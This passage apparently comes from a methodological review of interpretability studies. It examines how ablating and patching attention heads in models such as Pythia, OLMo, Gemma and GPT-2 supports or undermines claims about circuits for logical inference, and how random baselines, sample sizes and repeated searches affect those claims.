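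For each task, Xu selected heads by their attention pattern, usually the top five, replaced their outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. For many of these tests, Xu also removed equally many random heads from the same layers, with ten different draws. On the task with two names, the changes in percentage points were:

| Heads that attend from the end to | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
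|---|---|---|---|
| The right name | +7 (random: +2.7) | −17 (random: −9.6) | −18 (random: −0.5) |
| The repeated name | −33 (random: −4.4) | −32 (random: −6.6) | +1 (random: −10.6) |

In Pythia, removing the heads that attend to the right name slightly improved performance, while removing a third group, which attends to the previous token, cut accuracy by 82 points. In OLMoE, the heads that attend to the right name were clearly important. Heads with the same attention pattern can therefore be important in one model and apparently dispensable in another.

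When Xu removed both groups of heads in the table from Pythia together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the average logit difference fell from +4.00 to −0.47. The heads that attend to the right name therefore do seem to contribute, but the other group can make up for their removal. Accuracy alone can also miss an effect. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

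One task resembles the lookups in the logic problems. Given a prompt such as "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in", the model has to find Anna and return the right city. The five heads in Pythia that best matched the expected pattern put 30% to 40% of their attention on the right city, but removing them raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Removing any one of them also raised accuracy.

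These heads attended almost as much to the wrong city, and four of the five mainly attend to the first token of a text, regardless of the text's content. Xu excluded heads of that type and selected five others, whose removal lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. The same filter failed in OLMo, where it excluded heads that the model needed. Xu therefore recommends testing each head individually instead of relying on a general filter.

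The study is small, with one trained copy of each model, and Xu found only one clear case of heads that hurt performance on the task they seemed to support. Xu's report that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in only 57% of sentences also needs checking, because Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. The two studies used different sentences, but the gap is very large for the same model and task. GPT-2 small isn't one of Xu's three main models, so the other results don't depend on this figure.

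This problem affects the logic studies less than it may seem. Xu chose heads by attention and then tested whether they mattered. Hong and colleagues mostly patched heads first, then looked at the attention of those with large effects. Chen, Yan and colleagues also selected heads by how much damage removing them did, then sorted them by attention. These heads probably do affect the answer, and the main uncertainty is what they do. The exceptions are heads such as 25 and 26 in layer 9 of Mistral-7B, which were included in the circuit partly because of their attention patterns.

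As the Pythia example shows, a head can attend to the right city and still make the model less likely to name it. The direction of a head's effect therefore needs its own test, like the one on the weights of head 11.10 in GPT-2 Medium.

### The tests behind each logic circuit

The four main sets of logic experiments differ in how they guard against these problems. The table covers the tests of whole groups of heads and gives the sample sizes of the experiments that led to those tests.

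| Study | Sample size | What replaces a head's output | Random heads or other baseline | Prompts beyond the original set | MLPs left free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 90 per data set | Its average | The full model | Numbers, new wording, real words, 14 other forms | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | 60 in most experiments | Its value on the altered prompt | The full model and an empty circuit | Repeats of some experiments | Yes |
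| Chen, Yan and colleagues | 7,022 to 15,310 usable pairs per model and order | Its average | Random heads in the same layers | New prompts | Yes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 prompts to find the uncertain tokens | Zero | A random 3% of heads, three draws | ProntoQA and ProofWriter | Yes |

Every study left the MLPs free when it tested groups of heads, so none of them shows that attention heads alone are enough to make an inference.

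A random-head control helps most when the random heads come from the same layers as the selected ones. In one of Xu's tests, on continuing sequences such as the days of the week, removing five selected heads from OLMo's first layer cut accuracy by 81 points, but removing five random heads from the same layer cut it by 57.5 points on average. The effect can also vary widely between random draws. In Pythia, on the same task, it ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1. An average over three draws, as in Nguyen and colleagues' study, could easily be too high or too low.

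Kim and colleagues justify using a sample of 90 prompts by noting that the patching results were statistically significant (p < 0.05). At that level, testing each of GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads separately would flag about 19 by chance, unless the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The risk of false positives matters little for head 11.10, which several independent experiments support, but more for a head whose main evidence is a patching score.

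Testing a circuit on new prompts can show that the chosen heads still matter on other problems, but not whether a new search would select the same heads. Checking that requires repeating the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three searches, and at least five in models with a billion parameters or more.

### What survives if the circuit isn't unique

A claim that a model performs some step can still hold if a second circuit is found. Patching Gemma-2-9B's rule-locating heads in an otherwise normal run shifts the answer, and this would remain true even if other heads could also look up rules. Similarly, a second circuit would not undermine the evidence that head 11.10 in GPT-2 Medium carries a signal against the middle term.

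Such claims are most reliable when they are tested by changing part of an otherwise intact model. A circuit that works only in isolation may be doing something the full model never does, as the three-connection circuit suggests. So a sufficiency score alone, even one close to 100%, is weak evidence that the model uses a given step.

The claim that only these heads perform the step is much less secure. Gemma's circuit fails almost completely without its rule-locating heads, but in that test the researchers had also frozen every head outside the circuit, so no other head could take over. The result shows that the circuit's other nine heads depend on the rule-locating heads, but not that the full model does. One could repeat the search while excluding the 13 known heads, or penalise their reuse as Chen, Jin and colleagues did. If the best alternative circuit performed poorly, the original list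 would be much more convincing.

The knock-outs by Nguyen and colleagues and the necessity test by Kim and colleagues are better evidence that the chosen heads are necessary, because performance fell even though nothing prevented the rest of the model from compensating. Neither result shows that the chosen heads form the only circuit, since removing a component that several circuits share would disable all of them.

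Comparisons between models are the least certain. Gemma-2-27B's circuit seems more parallel than Gemma-2-9B's, and Llama seems to share different heads between steps than Qwen does. But in the copying task, repeated searches within one model found circuits that differed almost as much as those for different word-frequency bands. Without repeated searches in each model, it is unclear whether the logic circuits differ because of the models or because results vary between searches.
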